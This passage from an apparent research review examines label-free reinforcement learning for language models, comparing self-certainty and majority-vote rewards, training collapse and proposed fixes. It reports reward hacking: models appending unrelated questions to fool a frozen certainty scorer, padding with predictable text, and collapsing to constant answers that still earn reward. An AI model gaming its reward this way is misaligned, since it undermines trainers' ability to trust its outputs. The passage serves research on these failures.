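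That protection may be temporary. In *PRISM*, Ghimire, Feng and colleagues (2026) used the same base model, training problems and settings as Zhao and colleagues but trained for 300 steps, which they estimate is about six passes over MATH instead of one. The model still learned to append unrelated questions, even though its current version did the scoring.

### Does certainty still separate right from wrong?

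If certainty rose by the same amount for every answer, it would still be useful for ranking them. To check whether certainty still ranks right answers above wrong ones, researchers use the Mann–Whitney U test. Its statistic, U, is the number of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher certainty score. Dividing U by the total number of such pairs gives the AUROC.

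The test measures only discrimination. Self-certainty also has no upper limit, so it isn't a probability and can't be used directly in ECE, which compares confidence with accuracy.

On MATH500, Zhao and colleagues compared models trained with Intuitor to models trained with an answer key. Both kinds of training raised average self-certainty, but Intuitor raised it more. Self-certainty also separated right answers from wrong ones better after Intuitor training, with the lowest p-value and the largest effect size. Zhao and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had not learned to exploit its reward.

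Jin and colleagues found the opposite on code. They used models from step 105 of training to generate eight solutions to each of 279 LiveCodeBench problems, then compared right and wrong solutions on four certainty measures. Self-certainty training had raised the scores of both right and wrong solutions. The model trained on real tests separated them better on all four measures, including self-certainty. The other three certainty rewards gave the same result.

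Uniform inflation, which Jin and colleagues blame for the weaker separation between right and wrong solutions, cannot be the whole explanation. They measured separation with a rank-based statistic, which doesn't change if every score rises by the same amount. For separation to weaken, some wrong solutions must have overtaken right ones. That is worse for training than a uniform rise, which has no effect under GRPO.

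Ghimire and colleagues' results are harder to interpret. They report an effect size, r, for three models tested on MATH500 and conclude that self-certainty cannot reliably distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Their r values match the Mann-Whitney U divided by the number of pairs of one right and one wrong answer, which would make r the AUROC. For example, the Intuitor model got 62 of 500 problems right, which gives 62 × 438 = 27,156 pairs, and its U of 15,972 is 59% of that.

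| Model (all from Qwen2.5-3B) | Accuracy on MATH500 | AUROC of self-certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 57.8% | 0.44 |
| Intuitor, 300 steps | 12.4% | 0.59 |
| PRISM (self-certainty plus a second model that checks the reasoning) | 63.6% | 0.77 |

In the untrained model, certainty predicted correctness worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.44. The wrong answer had the higher certainty in 56% of pairs, and the p-value of 0.02 suggests that this was not random variation. Every method based on self-certainty assumes that correct answers tend to have higher certainty. But these pairs come from different questions, and GRPO only compares answers to the same question, where certainty could still have picked out the better ones.

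If it did not, the early gains of this model under Intuitor become easier to understand as better formatting.

After 300 steps of Intuitor, accuracy had fallen by 45 points, but the AUROC had risen to 0.59. By this measure, certainty was no less informative after the collapse than before training. However, 0.59 is still only slightly better than chance, and with the model wrong 88% of the time, certainty would do little to identify answers worth trusting.

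Ghimire and colleagues also tracked the average reward and accuracy of the training rollouts at each step. The two had almost no correlation under self-certainty, token entropy or trajectory entropy, so someone training without labels could not tell from the reward curve whether the model was improving. The lack of correlation is weaker evidence about whether the reward helped to choose among rollouts, since a score could rank the answers to each question perfectly while its average drifted for other reasons.

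### Why the findings conflict

The studies differ in domain, in how far training had gone and in how they measured separation. Domain seems the least important of these. Jin and colleagues saw certainty rise while accuracy fell when training on code, but Lu and colleagues and Ghimire and colleagues saw the same on mathematics, the domain Zhao and colleagues used.

The model's condition when tested probably matters more than how many steps or problems it has trained on. Zhao and colleagues tested a model that training had improved, while Jin and colleagues tested theirs after its responses had lost most of their length. Yet Zhao and colleagues' model had seen more problems, about 7,400 by the end of training, compared with about 6,700 by step 105 for Jin and colleagues' model. Lu and colleagues' Qwen3-1.7B had seen only about 5,100 when its accuracy reached zero.

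Larger models may also take longer to reach that state. In Ghimire and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5-7B still scored higher on MATH500 after six passes of Intuitor training over the harder DAPO problems (69.8%) than before training (61.4%). They do not report the separation for that model.

The starting models also differed. Zhao and colleagues began with a base model, many of whose wrong answers were probably rambling or unfinished. Jin and colleagues' model had already learned to write fluent solutions, so its wrong programs may have looked much like its right ones. Certainty could work better for detecting badly written responses than well-written but wrong ones.

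Some of the apparent conflict comes from the statistics. Jin and colleagues' r is a rank-biserial correlation, which equals twice the AUROC minus one, so 0 means no separation between right and wrong answers. Ghimire and colleagues' r appears to be the AUROC itself, for which no separation is 0.5. If so, their untrained model's 0.44 converts to −0.12 on Jin and colleagues' scale, where 0.44 would be a fairly good result. The p-values are also hard to compare because they depend on the number of right and wrong answers. In Ghimire and colleagues' results, they were almost the same for a model that did worse than chance and one that did better.

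All three comparisons also pool answers to different questions, so none shows whether certainty could rank eight attempts at one problem. Measuring AUROC within each question, on the same model throughout a run, would make the conflict easier to resolve.

### How confident mistakes distort the reward

Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, study the problem from the side of the reward. They compare the reward that each rollout received with the one an answer key would have given, and define three measures of bias:

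- **Reward noise** is the average absolute difference between the two rewards.
- **Self-feedback bias** is one minus the average difference between the reward used in training and the reward that the model's own outputs would produce. It is 1 when the model alone determines its reward.
- **Symmetry bias** measures whether the errors reward wrong answers more than they withhold reward from right ones. It is the ratio of under-rewarding to over-rewarding, minus the ratio that random errors would produce. Random errors hit right and wrong answers equally often, so the second ratio is the accuracy divided by the error rate. A negative value means too much over-rewarding.

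The 100-question example shows how these measures change under a majority vote. Before training, the vote wrongly rewards 60% of the samples on the 30 questions it gets wrong, or 18% of all samples. It wrongly withholds reward from another 6%. After full sharpening, it wrongly rewards 30% of all samples and withholds reward from none.

| Measure | Before training | After full sharpening |
|---|---|---|
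| Reward noise | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Self-feedback bias | 1 | 1 |
| Symmetry bias | 0.33 − 0.92 = −0.59 | 0 − 2.33 = −2.33 |

The vote picks the same answers throughout, but the reward gets noisier because more samples agree with the vote's mistakes. The errors also all become over-rewards. The table computes symmetry bias over the pooled samples from all 100 questions. Tan and colleagues define it per question, but under a majority vote a single question's value can never be negative, so the drift towards over-rewarding can only appear when the questions are pooled.

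When the majority vote is wrong, the reward noise on a question equals the frequency of the majority answer plus the frequency of the right one, so a more confident mistake makes the reward less accurate. When the vote is right, there is no noise, however narrow the majority. Rewarding each rollout by the frequency of its answer, as EMPO does, reduces the noise in some cases. Suppose five of eight rollouts answer 12, two answer 15, one answers 9, and the right answer is 15. The noise is 0.88 under a majority vote and 0.59 under the frequency reward. Tan and colleagues prove that the frequency reward has lower noise whenever the right answer is at least the second most common.

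To separate the effects of the three biases, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on synthetic arithmetic problems. They started with correct rewards, then introduced errors, varying their amount, their direction and how closely they were tied to the model's own predictions. More noise slowed learning, lowered the final accuracy and eventually caused collapse. At the same level of noise, over-rewarding did more harm than under-rewarding, because rewarding a wrong answer reinforces it, while withholding reward from a right answer only weakens its reinforcement.

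Self-feedback made both kinds of update stronger, helping on questions where the majority answer was right and hurting on those where it was wrong. This fits the view that training amplifies whatever the model already favours.

Tan and colleagues then measured the biases in actual label-free methods on the same arithmetic problems. Reward noise built up during training and shifted towards over-rewarding. Self-feedback was at its maximum for both the majority vote and the frequency reward, which is unavoidable when a single model supplies the votes. Using a language model as a judge reduced self-feedback overall, but it could remain high on wrong answers. Because the model was small and arithmetic has unambiguous answers, the experiment is better evidence for the mechanism than for the size of the effect elsewhere.

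### Are the most confident answers reliable?

A user may only need a model's most confident answers to be right and can send the rest to a person for review. Ma, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Less Data Approximates More*, tested this on cybersecurity questions with Qwen2.5-3B. They ranked the model's answers by confidence and calculated an error score for the most confident 5%, 10% and 20%. Because the score depends only on the ranking, it works for measures such as self-certainty that are not probabilities.

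Ma, Lee and colleagues ranked the answers once by self-certainty, which Intuitor's training directly rewards, and once by SAR (Shifting Attention to Relevance), a confidence measure that gives more weight to tokens that matter to the meaning. They consider SAR the fairer test because no method in the comparison was trained on it.

| Training | SAR: top 5% | SAR: top 10% | SAR: top 20% | Self-certainty: top 5% | Self-certainty: top 10% | Self-certainty: top 20% |
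|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.0 | 60.4 | 51.2 | 45.3 | 47.0 | 45.9 |
| Answer key (GRPO) | 36.7 | 40.0 | 38.3 | 20.4 | 30.7 | 34.5 |
| Intuitor | 28.3 | 25.4 | 24.9 | 24.9 | 19.6 | 18.2 |

Intuitor's most confident answers were much more reliable than the untrained model's. They were also more reliable than those of the model trained with an answer key, except in the top 5% by self-certainty. This is better than the studies of collapse would suggest.

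However, Intuitor's error score got worse under both measures as the selection narrowed from the top 20% to the top 5%. A user who raised the confidence threshold would have gotten less reliable answers. The untrained model had the same problem under SAR, to a greater degree, so Intuitor did not create it. The model trained with an answer key did not have this problem under self-certainty, where its top 5% was clearly its most reliable group.

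These differences rest on few answers, because the top 5% of a 500-question benchmark is 25 answers. The score depends on accuracy as well as discrimination, since a model that makes fewer mistakes has fewer to be confident about. When Ma, Lee and colleagues limited the training data, Intuitor got 70.0% of the benchmark right, GRPO 66.0% and the untrained model 55.6%. Intuitor also had more training questions, with 3,000 unlabelled ones against 100 labelled ones for GRPO.

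In the same study, self-certainty climbed steeply during training with Intuitor but stayed flat when the model learned from worked solutions. In the limited-data comparison, Intuitor ended with the highest self-certainty and the lowest accuracy of the methods plotted.

### Ground-truth training inflates confidence too

Training with an answer key does not prevent overconfidence. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B using GRPO with rewards based on correct answers, and measured its confidence on AIME 2024 using eight responses per problem. Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, so the model became almost equally confident in all its responses.

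Positive calibration error (PCE) measures overconfidence by restricting expected calibration error (ECE) to the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. Ordinary ECE can fall simply because a model becomes more accurate. PCE rose from 0.312 to 0.362 during training, a modest increase in an already large error. Models from several families had an ECE above 0.3 on AMC problems without this training, so much of the overconfidence was there from the start.

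The absolute confidence values are hard to interpret because they don't seem to match their definition. Ma, Wen and colleagues define confidence as the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in a response. A 500-token response would need an average token probability of about 0.9997 to reach 0.88. The reported values look more like a per-token average, or the probability of the final answer alone. A per-token average doesn't estimate the chance of being right, and on hard problems such as AIME's it would make almost any model look overconfident. The rise in confidence during training is therefore more informative than the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy.

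Ma, Wen and colleagues argue that overconfidence follows from the objective because, without an entropy bonus, any optimal model gives one correct response a probability of 1. This claim about optimal models is too strong, because a model that divides its probability among several correct responses earns the same reward. GRPO may still drift towards a single response, since random differences between samples tend to reinforce themselves.

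Full confidence in a correct response to a training question is justified, but it becomes overconfidence when it carries over to new questions that the model gets wrong. Label-free training has this problem too, and it also produces unjustified confidence on the training questions themselves. In the 100-question example, training with an answer key could in principle bring both confidence and accuracy to 100%, because the right answer already appears in 20% of the samples on the 30 difficult questions. Training on the majority vote stops at 70% accuracy.

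In Jin and colleagues' code runs, self-certainty rose sharply under all four certainty rewards but barely changed under training on real tests, which suggests that certainty rewards also inflate confidence more. The two findings on ground-truth training are not directly comparable because they come from different models, tasks and measures of confidence.

Ma, Wen and colleagues also explain why correcting overconfidence can reduce accuracy. If more confident responses tend to be right, then making right responses more likely also raises average confidence, which an overconfident model needs to lower. However, their proof treats accuracy as a fixed target. Higher accuracy also narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy, and when confidence varies as little as it did on AIME, this could easily outweigh the rise in average confidence.

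In the DCPO paper's experiments on AIME 2024, two methods that add a calibration term to ground-truth training reduced ECE and PCE but were less accurate than plain GRPO. One of them, RLCR, uses the Brier score. In DCPO, the model states its confidence after its reasoning. DCPO rewards the reasoning for correctness and the stated confidence for calibration, and keeps the two updates separate. Across five mathematics benchmarks, it matched GRPO's accuracy and had an ECE of 0.128, compared with 0.435 for the untrained model.

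DCPO still needs an answer key, because its target for the stated confidence combines whether the response was right with the share of the group's rollouts that were right. Without a key, the closest substitute for that share is the majority answer's share of the vote, which in the 100-question example rises to 100% while accuracy stops at 70%.

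## Can collapse be prevented, and does prevention need labels?

Several fixes keep label-free training stable for longer, and some use no labels. It is less clear whether they prevent collapse or only delay it, because most of the runs were short and a model that always gives the same answer usually still earns the full reward. Someone training a model can tell when to stop by using labels on as little as 1% of the data. The experiments use models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, trained almost entirely on mathematics.

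### Frozen scorers and frozen answers

The feedback loop between a model and its own reward drives collapse. Freezing the source of the reward breaks the loop, but two experiments that did this have results that seem to conflict.

Zhao and colleagues computed the self-certainty reward with a frozen copy of the starting model, and the model in training learned to exploit it by appending already solved problems to its output. Shafayat and colleagues had Qwen2.5-Math-7B vote on the training questions before training, stored the winning answers and trained the model to match them. This was much more stable than letting the current model vote, and accuracy on new questions was about as good.

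One experiment froze the scorer, and the other froze the answers. A frozen scorer scores any text, including text that the starting model would never have written, so the model in training can keep searching for text that scores well. A stored answer is a fixed target, so extra text doesn't help a response match it, and answering 1 to every question earns reward only where the stored answer is 1.

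| Source of the reward | Can extra text raise the reward? | Can a response that ignores the question earn a high reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Current model's certainty | Yes | Yes |
| Frozen model's certainty | Yes | Yes |
| Current model's vote | No | Yes |
| Frozen model's vote | No | No |

Letting the scorer change with the model may only delay this exploitation, since the appended questions came back in Ghimire and colleagues' longer run. For larger runs, Zhao and colleagues suggest updating the scorer periodically or mixing frozen and current scores. Neither method would change the first two rows of the table.

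Frozen answers don't improve when the model's reasoning does, so a model that fits them perfectly reproduces the starting model's votes, including the wrong ones. Shafayat and colleagues nevertheless conclude that updating the labels during training may bring little benefit. The protection that frozen answers give against collapse also depends on sampling new responses, since training still collapsed when He and colleagues froze the rollouts along with the votes.

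### A teacher that changes slowly

A compromise is to let the labels improve, but slowly. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, tested this on Qwen and Llama models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. In one version, which they call Co-rewarding-II, a second copy of the model acts as a teacher. For each question the teacher writes eight responses and takes a vote, and the model in training, the student, earns a reward for matching the teacher's majority answer. After each step the teacher's parameters move slightly towards the student's:

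new teacher = α × old teacher + (1 − α) × student

The weight α rises from 0.99 to 0.9999 over the run, so the teacher changes fastest at the start. After 300 steps on this schedule, the teacher's parameters are a weighted average in which the starting model still counts for a little under a quarter, students from the first half of the run for just over half, and students from the second half for the rest. If the student starts answering 0 to every question late in the run, the teacher will therefore keep giving sensible answers for a long time, and the student will lose reward for answering 0.

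Another version, Co-rewarding-I, has no teacher. Before training, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, rewords every question and changes its real-world setting while keeping the mathematics and the answer the same. The model being trained answers both forms, and the majority answer to each form becomes the pseudo-label for the other. This brings in some outside information, because the method relies on the larger model to keep the answer the same. Co-rewarding-III combines the two ideas.

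The table shows accuracy after training on about 14,100 DAPO problems.

| Model and benchmark | Untrained | Answer key | Majority vote | Rewritten questions (I) | Slow teacher (II) | Both (III) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base, MATH500 | 72.4 | 86.6 | 78.6 | 78.4 | 80.6 | 81.6 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, AMC | 20.9 | 61.8 | 50.0 | 51.2 | 54.4 | 53.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, MATH500 | 71.2 | 83.6 | 73.4 | 73.8 | 77.8 | 79.2 |
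| Qwen3-4B-Base, AMC | 21.1 | 52.9 | 40.8 | 43.8 | 48.5 | 49.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, MATH500 | 39.2 | 49.4 | 42.8 | 46.0 | 49.8 | 48.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, AMC | 10.5 | 25.9 | 17.6 | 20.9 | 19.7 | 21.8 |

The slow teacher beat plain voting in every row and stayed stable on every training set. On the two Qwen models, it closed only part of the gap to training with the answer key. The scores for plain voting probably come from checkpoints saved before the collapse, since its pseudo-label accuracy fell to nearly zero in the Qwen runs and a collapsed model would be unlikely to score 78.6% on MATH500. If so, the comparison understates the benefit of stability.

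The rewritten questions did less to prevent collapse. Training with them was stable on MATH but still collapsed on DAPO, presumably because a model that answers 0 to both forms of a question earns the full reward on both. Zhang and colleagues argue that the benefit comes from exchanging labels between the two forms, not from the additional data, but the exchange had only a modest effect in their own control experiment. Qwen3-8B-Base trained on MATH scored 79.8% on MATH500 and 89.8% on GSM8K with the original questions alone, 80.2% and 93.5% with both forms of each question but no exchange of labels, and 81.2% and 93.7% with the exchange. On GSM8K, nearly all of the gain came from having twice as many questions.

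They also froze the teacher, which makes the method much like Shafayat and colleagues' stored answers. The frozen teacher's labels stayed about as accurate throughout training, while the slowly updated teacher's labels became more accurate. On DAPO, updating the teacher added 2.6 points on MATH500 for Qwen3-8B-Base and 4.8 points for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Letting the labels improve therefore seems to help, but only by a few points, and it requires a second model that generates as many responses as the first.

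The slow teacher had no clear advantage where collapse was not a threat. Qwen3-8B-Base, trained and tested on the same 83 AMC problems, reached 48.6% with the slow teacher and 50.9% with plain voting.

### Votes weighted by confidence

Plain voting counts every response equally, however certain the model was of it. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposed SCOPE, which weights each vote by the model's certainty. SCOPE splits a response into steps at the blank lines and averages a measure much like self-certainty over the tokens of each step. It then averages the step scores, so that a long step of routine algebra cannot hide a doubtful step elsewhere.

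Weighting votes by confidence can change the winner only when the vote is fairly close. If one answer has three votes and another has two, the second wins when its responses are on average more than 1.5 times as confident. With 20 votes against 18, they need to be just over 11% more confident.

SCOPE also divides the 64 responses to a question into subgroups, each with its own pseudo-label. To choose a subgroup's label, it draws 32 responses at random from all 64, with replacement, and takes a weighted vote among them. When one answer dominates, all the subgroups get the same label. When two answers are nearly tied, different subgroups often get different labels, so both answers earn some reward. SCOPE picks the subgroup size by trading off agreement within the subgroups against the number of different labels.

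When trained and tested on the same benchmark questions, SCOPE beat TTRL on average for all four models, by 4.4 points for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 4.0 for Qwen3-8B and about 2 for the other two. It's less clear that better labels caused the gain. Pseudo-label accuracy for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rose from 25.4% to 30.7%, so about seven labels in ten were still wrong. Weighted voting without subgroups accounted for most of that rise, yet it scored 16.7% on AIME 2024, against 16.5% for TTRL. Subgroups with unweighted votes scored 20.4%, and both parts together scored 22.5%. The benefit seems to come mainly from dividing the reward among several plausible answers, much as EMPO does. But the full six-point gain on AIME 2024 is only about two problems.

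These results say little about collapse, because SCOPE's benchmarks have 30 to 500 questions, and training on small sets rarely collapses anyway.

### Comparing certainty at many points

In October 2026, Lu and colleagues tried to repair the certainty reward itself. Their method is called SIF (selective internal feedback), and it replaces a response's average self-certainty with a series of comparisons:

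1. The program sets aside responses that are too short, with a threshold of 550 tokens.
2. For each remaining response, it sorts the tokens from most to least certain and averages self-certainty within ten windows spread along this ranking.
3. One response beats another if its average is higher in at least eight of the ten windows.
4. A response earns a reward of 1 if it beats at least three quarters of the others, and 0 if it does not.
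5. If every response to a question has the same reward, the question produces no update.

With eight eligible responses, a response must beat six of the other seven to earn the reward, so at most two can earn it and often none will. Intuitor, by contrast, always reinforces the most confident response, however small its lead.

Lu and colleagues based the ten windows on an experiment that rewarded only part of the ranking. Rewarding the most certain tenth of the tokens gave quick gains that later disappeared. Rewarding the least certain tenth preserved more of the gains, and accuracy on validation problems ended at about 60%. Averaging certainty over the whole response mixes these signals, and a high average can hide a few very uncertain tokens.

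Lu and colleagues trained three models on MATH and tested them on 12 mathematics and science benchmarks. For the other methods, they used the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy, so later collapse did not lower those methods' scores.

| Model | Untrained | Intuitor | TTRL | SIF, last checkpoint | SIF, best checkpoint | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 24.68 | 24.91 | 27.07 | 26.17 | 26.89 | 27.55 |
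| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 24.02 | 34.48 | 35.56 | 39.19 | 39.09 | 36.09 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.18 | 43.46 | 43.72 | 45.29 | 46.61 | 43.81 |

SIF's last checkpoint beat Intuitor's best checkpoint on all three models. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B it also beat training with the answer key by three points, which is surprising for a method that uses no correctness labels. Much of the gain may again come from eliciting ability the model already had. The untrained model scored lower on GSM8K's grade-school problems (33.0%) than on MATH500's competition problems (50.0%), and SIF raised these scores to 79.6% and 73.3%. Lu and colleagues' comparison did not include a random-reward control, which would help separate elicitation from learning.

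In the controls that they did run, simpler changes did not stop the collapse. Giving a reward of 1 to the two responses with the highest average certainty, and 0 to the rest, raised Qwen3-1.7B's peak accuracy, but its final accuracy was 6.1%. Randomly discarding up to 40% of the responses under Intuitor's reward left final accuracy at 15.1% or lower. In another comparison, setting a minimum length helped a little, with a final accuracy of 65.2%, against 62.7% for Intuitor and 72.7% for SIF.

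SIF's formula still allows one known route to collapse, which is padding a response with very predictable text. The windows sit at fixed fractions of the ranking, so a long stretch of such text moves all but the last window, which covers the least certain tokens, to more certain tokens. A padded response could therefore score higher than the same response without padding. In the experiments, repetition increased slowly with SIF. The most common word's share of a response rose from 9.4% to 10.1% between the best and last checkpoints, compared with a rise from 9.1% to 11.5% for Intuitor.

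### Do the repairs hold up in other people's experiments?

Each repaired method beat its predecessors in the paper that introduced it, but the advantage often disappeared when another team tested the method. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, SCOPE averaged 0.1 points below TTRL on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 1.3 points below on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 0.3 points above on Qwen3-1.7B. In the SCOPE paper, the version of Co-rewarding with rewritten questions averaged 39.9% on Qwen3-1.7B and 52.5% on Qwen3-8B, compared with 41.9% and 58.2% for TTRL.

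Different settings may explain some of this. SCOPE's developers trained on the test questions, whereas Lu and colleagues trained on MATH. But a method that helps only in its own developers' setting is a weak remedy, because someone training without labels cannot compare several methods to see which one works. These studies include no outside test of SIF.

### Prevention or delay?

Showing that a method prevents collapse requires running it well past the point where plain label-free training fails. In He and colleagues' experiments, plain voting at its most stable settings collapsed after about four passes over the data. Zhang and colleagues trained for 100 to 330 steps of 128 questions, depending on the training set, or between two and four passes, with just under three on DAPO. Lu and colleagues ran SIF's test-time experiments for 80 steps, except the one comparing versions of the method,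 which ran for 40.

Within these limits the methods prevented collapse, while the baselines collapsed in the same number of steps. But there are signs of slow decline. Under SIF, accuracy on the training batches rose from 60.6% early on to 75.2% midway, then fell to 71.1% by the end. That drop was about a tenth as large as Intuitor's, which went from 68.6% to 24.6% over the second half. Shafayat and colleagues likewise warn that their runs on the easiest third of DAPO, which did not collapse, might collapse with more training.

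The objectives give another reason to expect delayed collapse rather than prevention. A student and teacher that both answer 0 to every question agree perfectly, and so do a model's answers when it gives 0 to both forms of every question. The slow teacher still follows the student, but with a lag. With α at 0.9999, it would need about 6,900 steps to move halfway to a student that had stopped changing, about 20 times the length of the runs.

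Using stored answers from a frozen model removes the loop, while the other methods only lengthen it, because a constant answer does not earn the full reward. Training can still be unstable, since one model in an earlier experiment tended to collapse even with the correct answers and no KL penalty. There also seems to be a trade-off, because labels that can improve with the model can also get worse with it.

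### Errors that the model's own signals cannot expose

Even a method that never collapsed would be limited by the model's own mistakes. More rollouts reduce the sampling noise in a majority vote, but they cannot make the model's most likely answer right. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang et al., November 2026) bounds the error of a model trained on such votes. The share of questions on which the most likely answer is wrong is a separate term in the bound, and neither more rollouts nor more training questions reduce it.

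They call this part of the error generally unidentifiable without external supervision. For example, suppose 70% of a model's rollouts answer 12 and 30% answer 15. The votes, the token certainties and the votes of any teacher copied from the model are the same whether the right answer is 12 or 15. A training program that uses only these quantities must therefore make the same update in both cases, and in one of them the update is wrong.

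This argument also applies to SCOPE and SIF. They assume that when the majority answer is wrong, some other feature of the model's certainty will favour the right one. This may be true on average, and the results suggest that it sometimes is, but no one can confirm it for a new subject without some known answers.

The word "generally" leaves some room for exceptions. Rewriting a question can expose a mistake that depends on the wording, because the model then answers the two versions differently, but it doesn't expose a misconception that the model applies to both. The argument also treats the model as fixed at each update. Training on other questions can change which answer the model prefers, which is presumably how TTRL ended up more accurate than the starting model's vote.

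Wang and colleagues' own method, PC-Dr.DPO, therefore deals only with sampling noise. It turns each vote into pairs of responses, one that matches the majority answer and one that does not, and trains the model to prefer the matching response. When a question's votes are scattered, the method gives more weight to pairs in which the current model already has that preference. Suppose the model prefers the matching response with probability 0.8 in one pair and 0.4 in another. The first pair might get twice the weight of the second at a setting for reliable votes, and 16 times the weight at a setting for unreliable ones. Pairs in which the model already prefers the matching response change it less, so the update is smaller when votes are scattered.

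The method matched or beat the strongest TTRL baseline in 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark. But it shrinks the update less when more of the votes agree, so a nearly unanimous wrong answer gets almost the full update. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong majority like this can look highly reliable.

### What a few labels can do

Deciding when to stop training is the use of labels that requires the fewest. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of the DAPO dataset, about 174 problems, and measured accuracy on it during training. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on the held-out problems as on the separate test benchmarks, and stopping there kept accuracy close to its best on all of them. A slow decline of a point or two might not be detectable with so few problems, but a collapse would be, because the drop is much larger.

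Early stopping preserves the peak but does not raise it, and on DAPO that peak was well below what training with an answer key achieved. Early stopping also requires labelled problems that resemble the rest of the data, which are hardest to obtain in the subjects where label-free training would be most useful.

A sudden jump in the vote reward could reveal some collapses without labels. In Shafayat and colleagues' runs, the reward jumped just as accuracy began to fall. The jump is more informative than the level, because on the easiest third of the problems the reward quickly climbed to about 0.9 and stayed there while accuracy held up. With certainty rewards, the average reward can rise smoothly while accuracy improves and then declines, so there may be no jump to detect.

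Labels can also correct the training itself. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, a limited number of labels helped most on questions where right answers had been outvoted. But identifying these questions requires knowing the right answer, so a trainer has to guess which ones to label. Labeling a question that every rollout got wrong doesn't help either, because GRPO then makes no update.

Ghimire and colleagues' PRISM gets outside information from a process reward model, a second model that rates the individual steps of a solution, and adds its scores to the self-certainty reward. PRISM improved Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy over the same 300 training steps in which self-certainty alone made it collapse. This is one of the clearest examples of preventing collapse in this literature.

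Process reward models usually learn from solution steps that people or programs have marked as right or wrong. PRISM needs no answers to its training questions, but it therefore depends on labels collected earlier. It also reintroduces a frozen scorer that will rate any text, so a model trained for longer might learn to exploit it. A process reward model is probably harder to fool than a certainty score, because it is trained to detect mistakes. Its protection should be weakest on subjects and styles of argument missing from its training data.

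### Rewards that do not depend on confidence

For some tasks, a program can check answers without an answer key. In the number game Countdown, a player combines given numbers to reach a target, for example using 3, 5, 8 and 25 to make 88. Finding a solution takes some searching, but a few lines of code can check that 25 × 3 + 8 + 5 equals 88 and uses each number once. A model that gives the same answer to every question fails on nearly all of them, and a model that confidently proposes 25 × 3 + 8 − 5 gets no reward, however often it repeats it.

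Shafayat and colleagues describe this in terms of a generation-verification gap, which is positive when a procedure for choosing among a model's answers is right more often than a single answer is. A majority vote can produce such a gap, which makes self-training possible. But the gap closes as the rollouts agree more. If they all give the same answer, the vote is right only as often as a single response, and it provides no further training signal. An independent check keeps its advantage as long as the model's answers to a question are sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

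If a program checks the arithmetic, the reward is as reliable as an answer key. But when the model judges its own solutions, the same parameters that produced a mistake also judge it, and training can change how the model judges as well as how it solves. Self-verification therefore helps only to the extent that checking is easier for the model than solving, and that its judgements stay accurate as it trains on them.

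Code offers a larger supply of checkable questions. Shafayat and colleagues cite *Absolute Zero*, in which a language model invents programming problems of suitable difficulty and solves them, and a program checks the solutions by running the code. This method needs no human labels and doesn't reward confidence. But it requires a checker that gives correct results independently of the model, and no such checker exists for essays, medical advice or long legal arguments.
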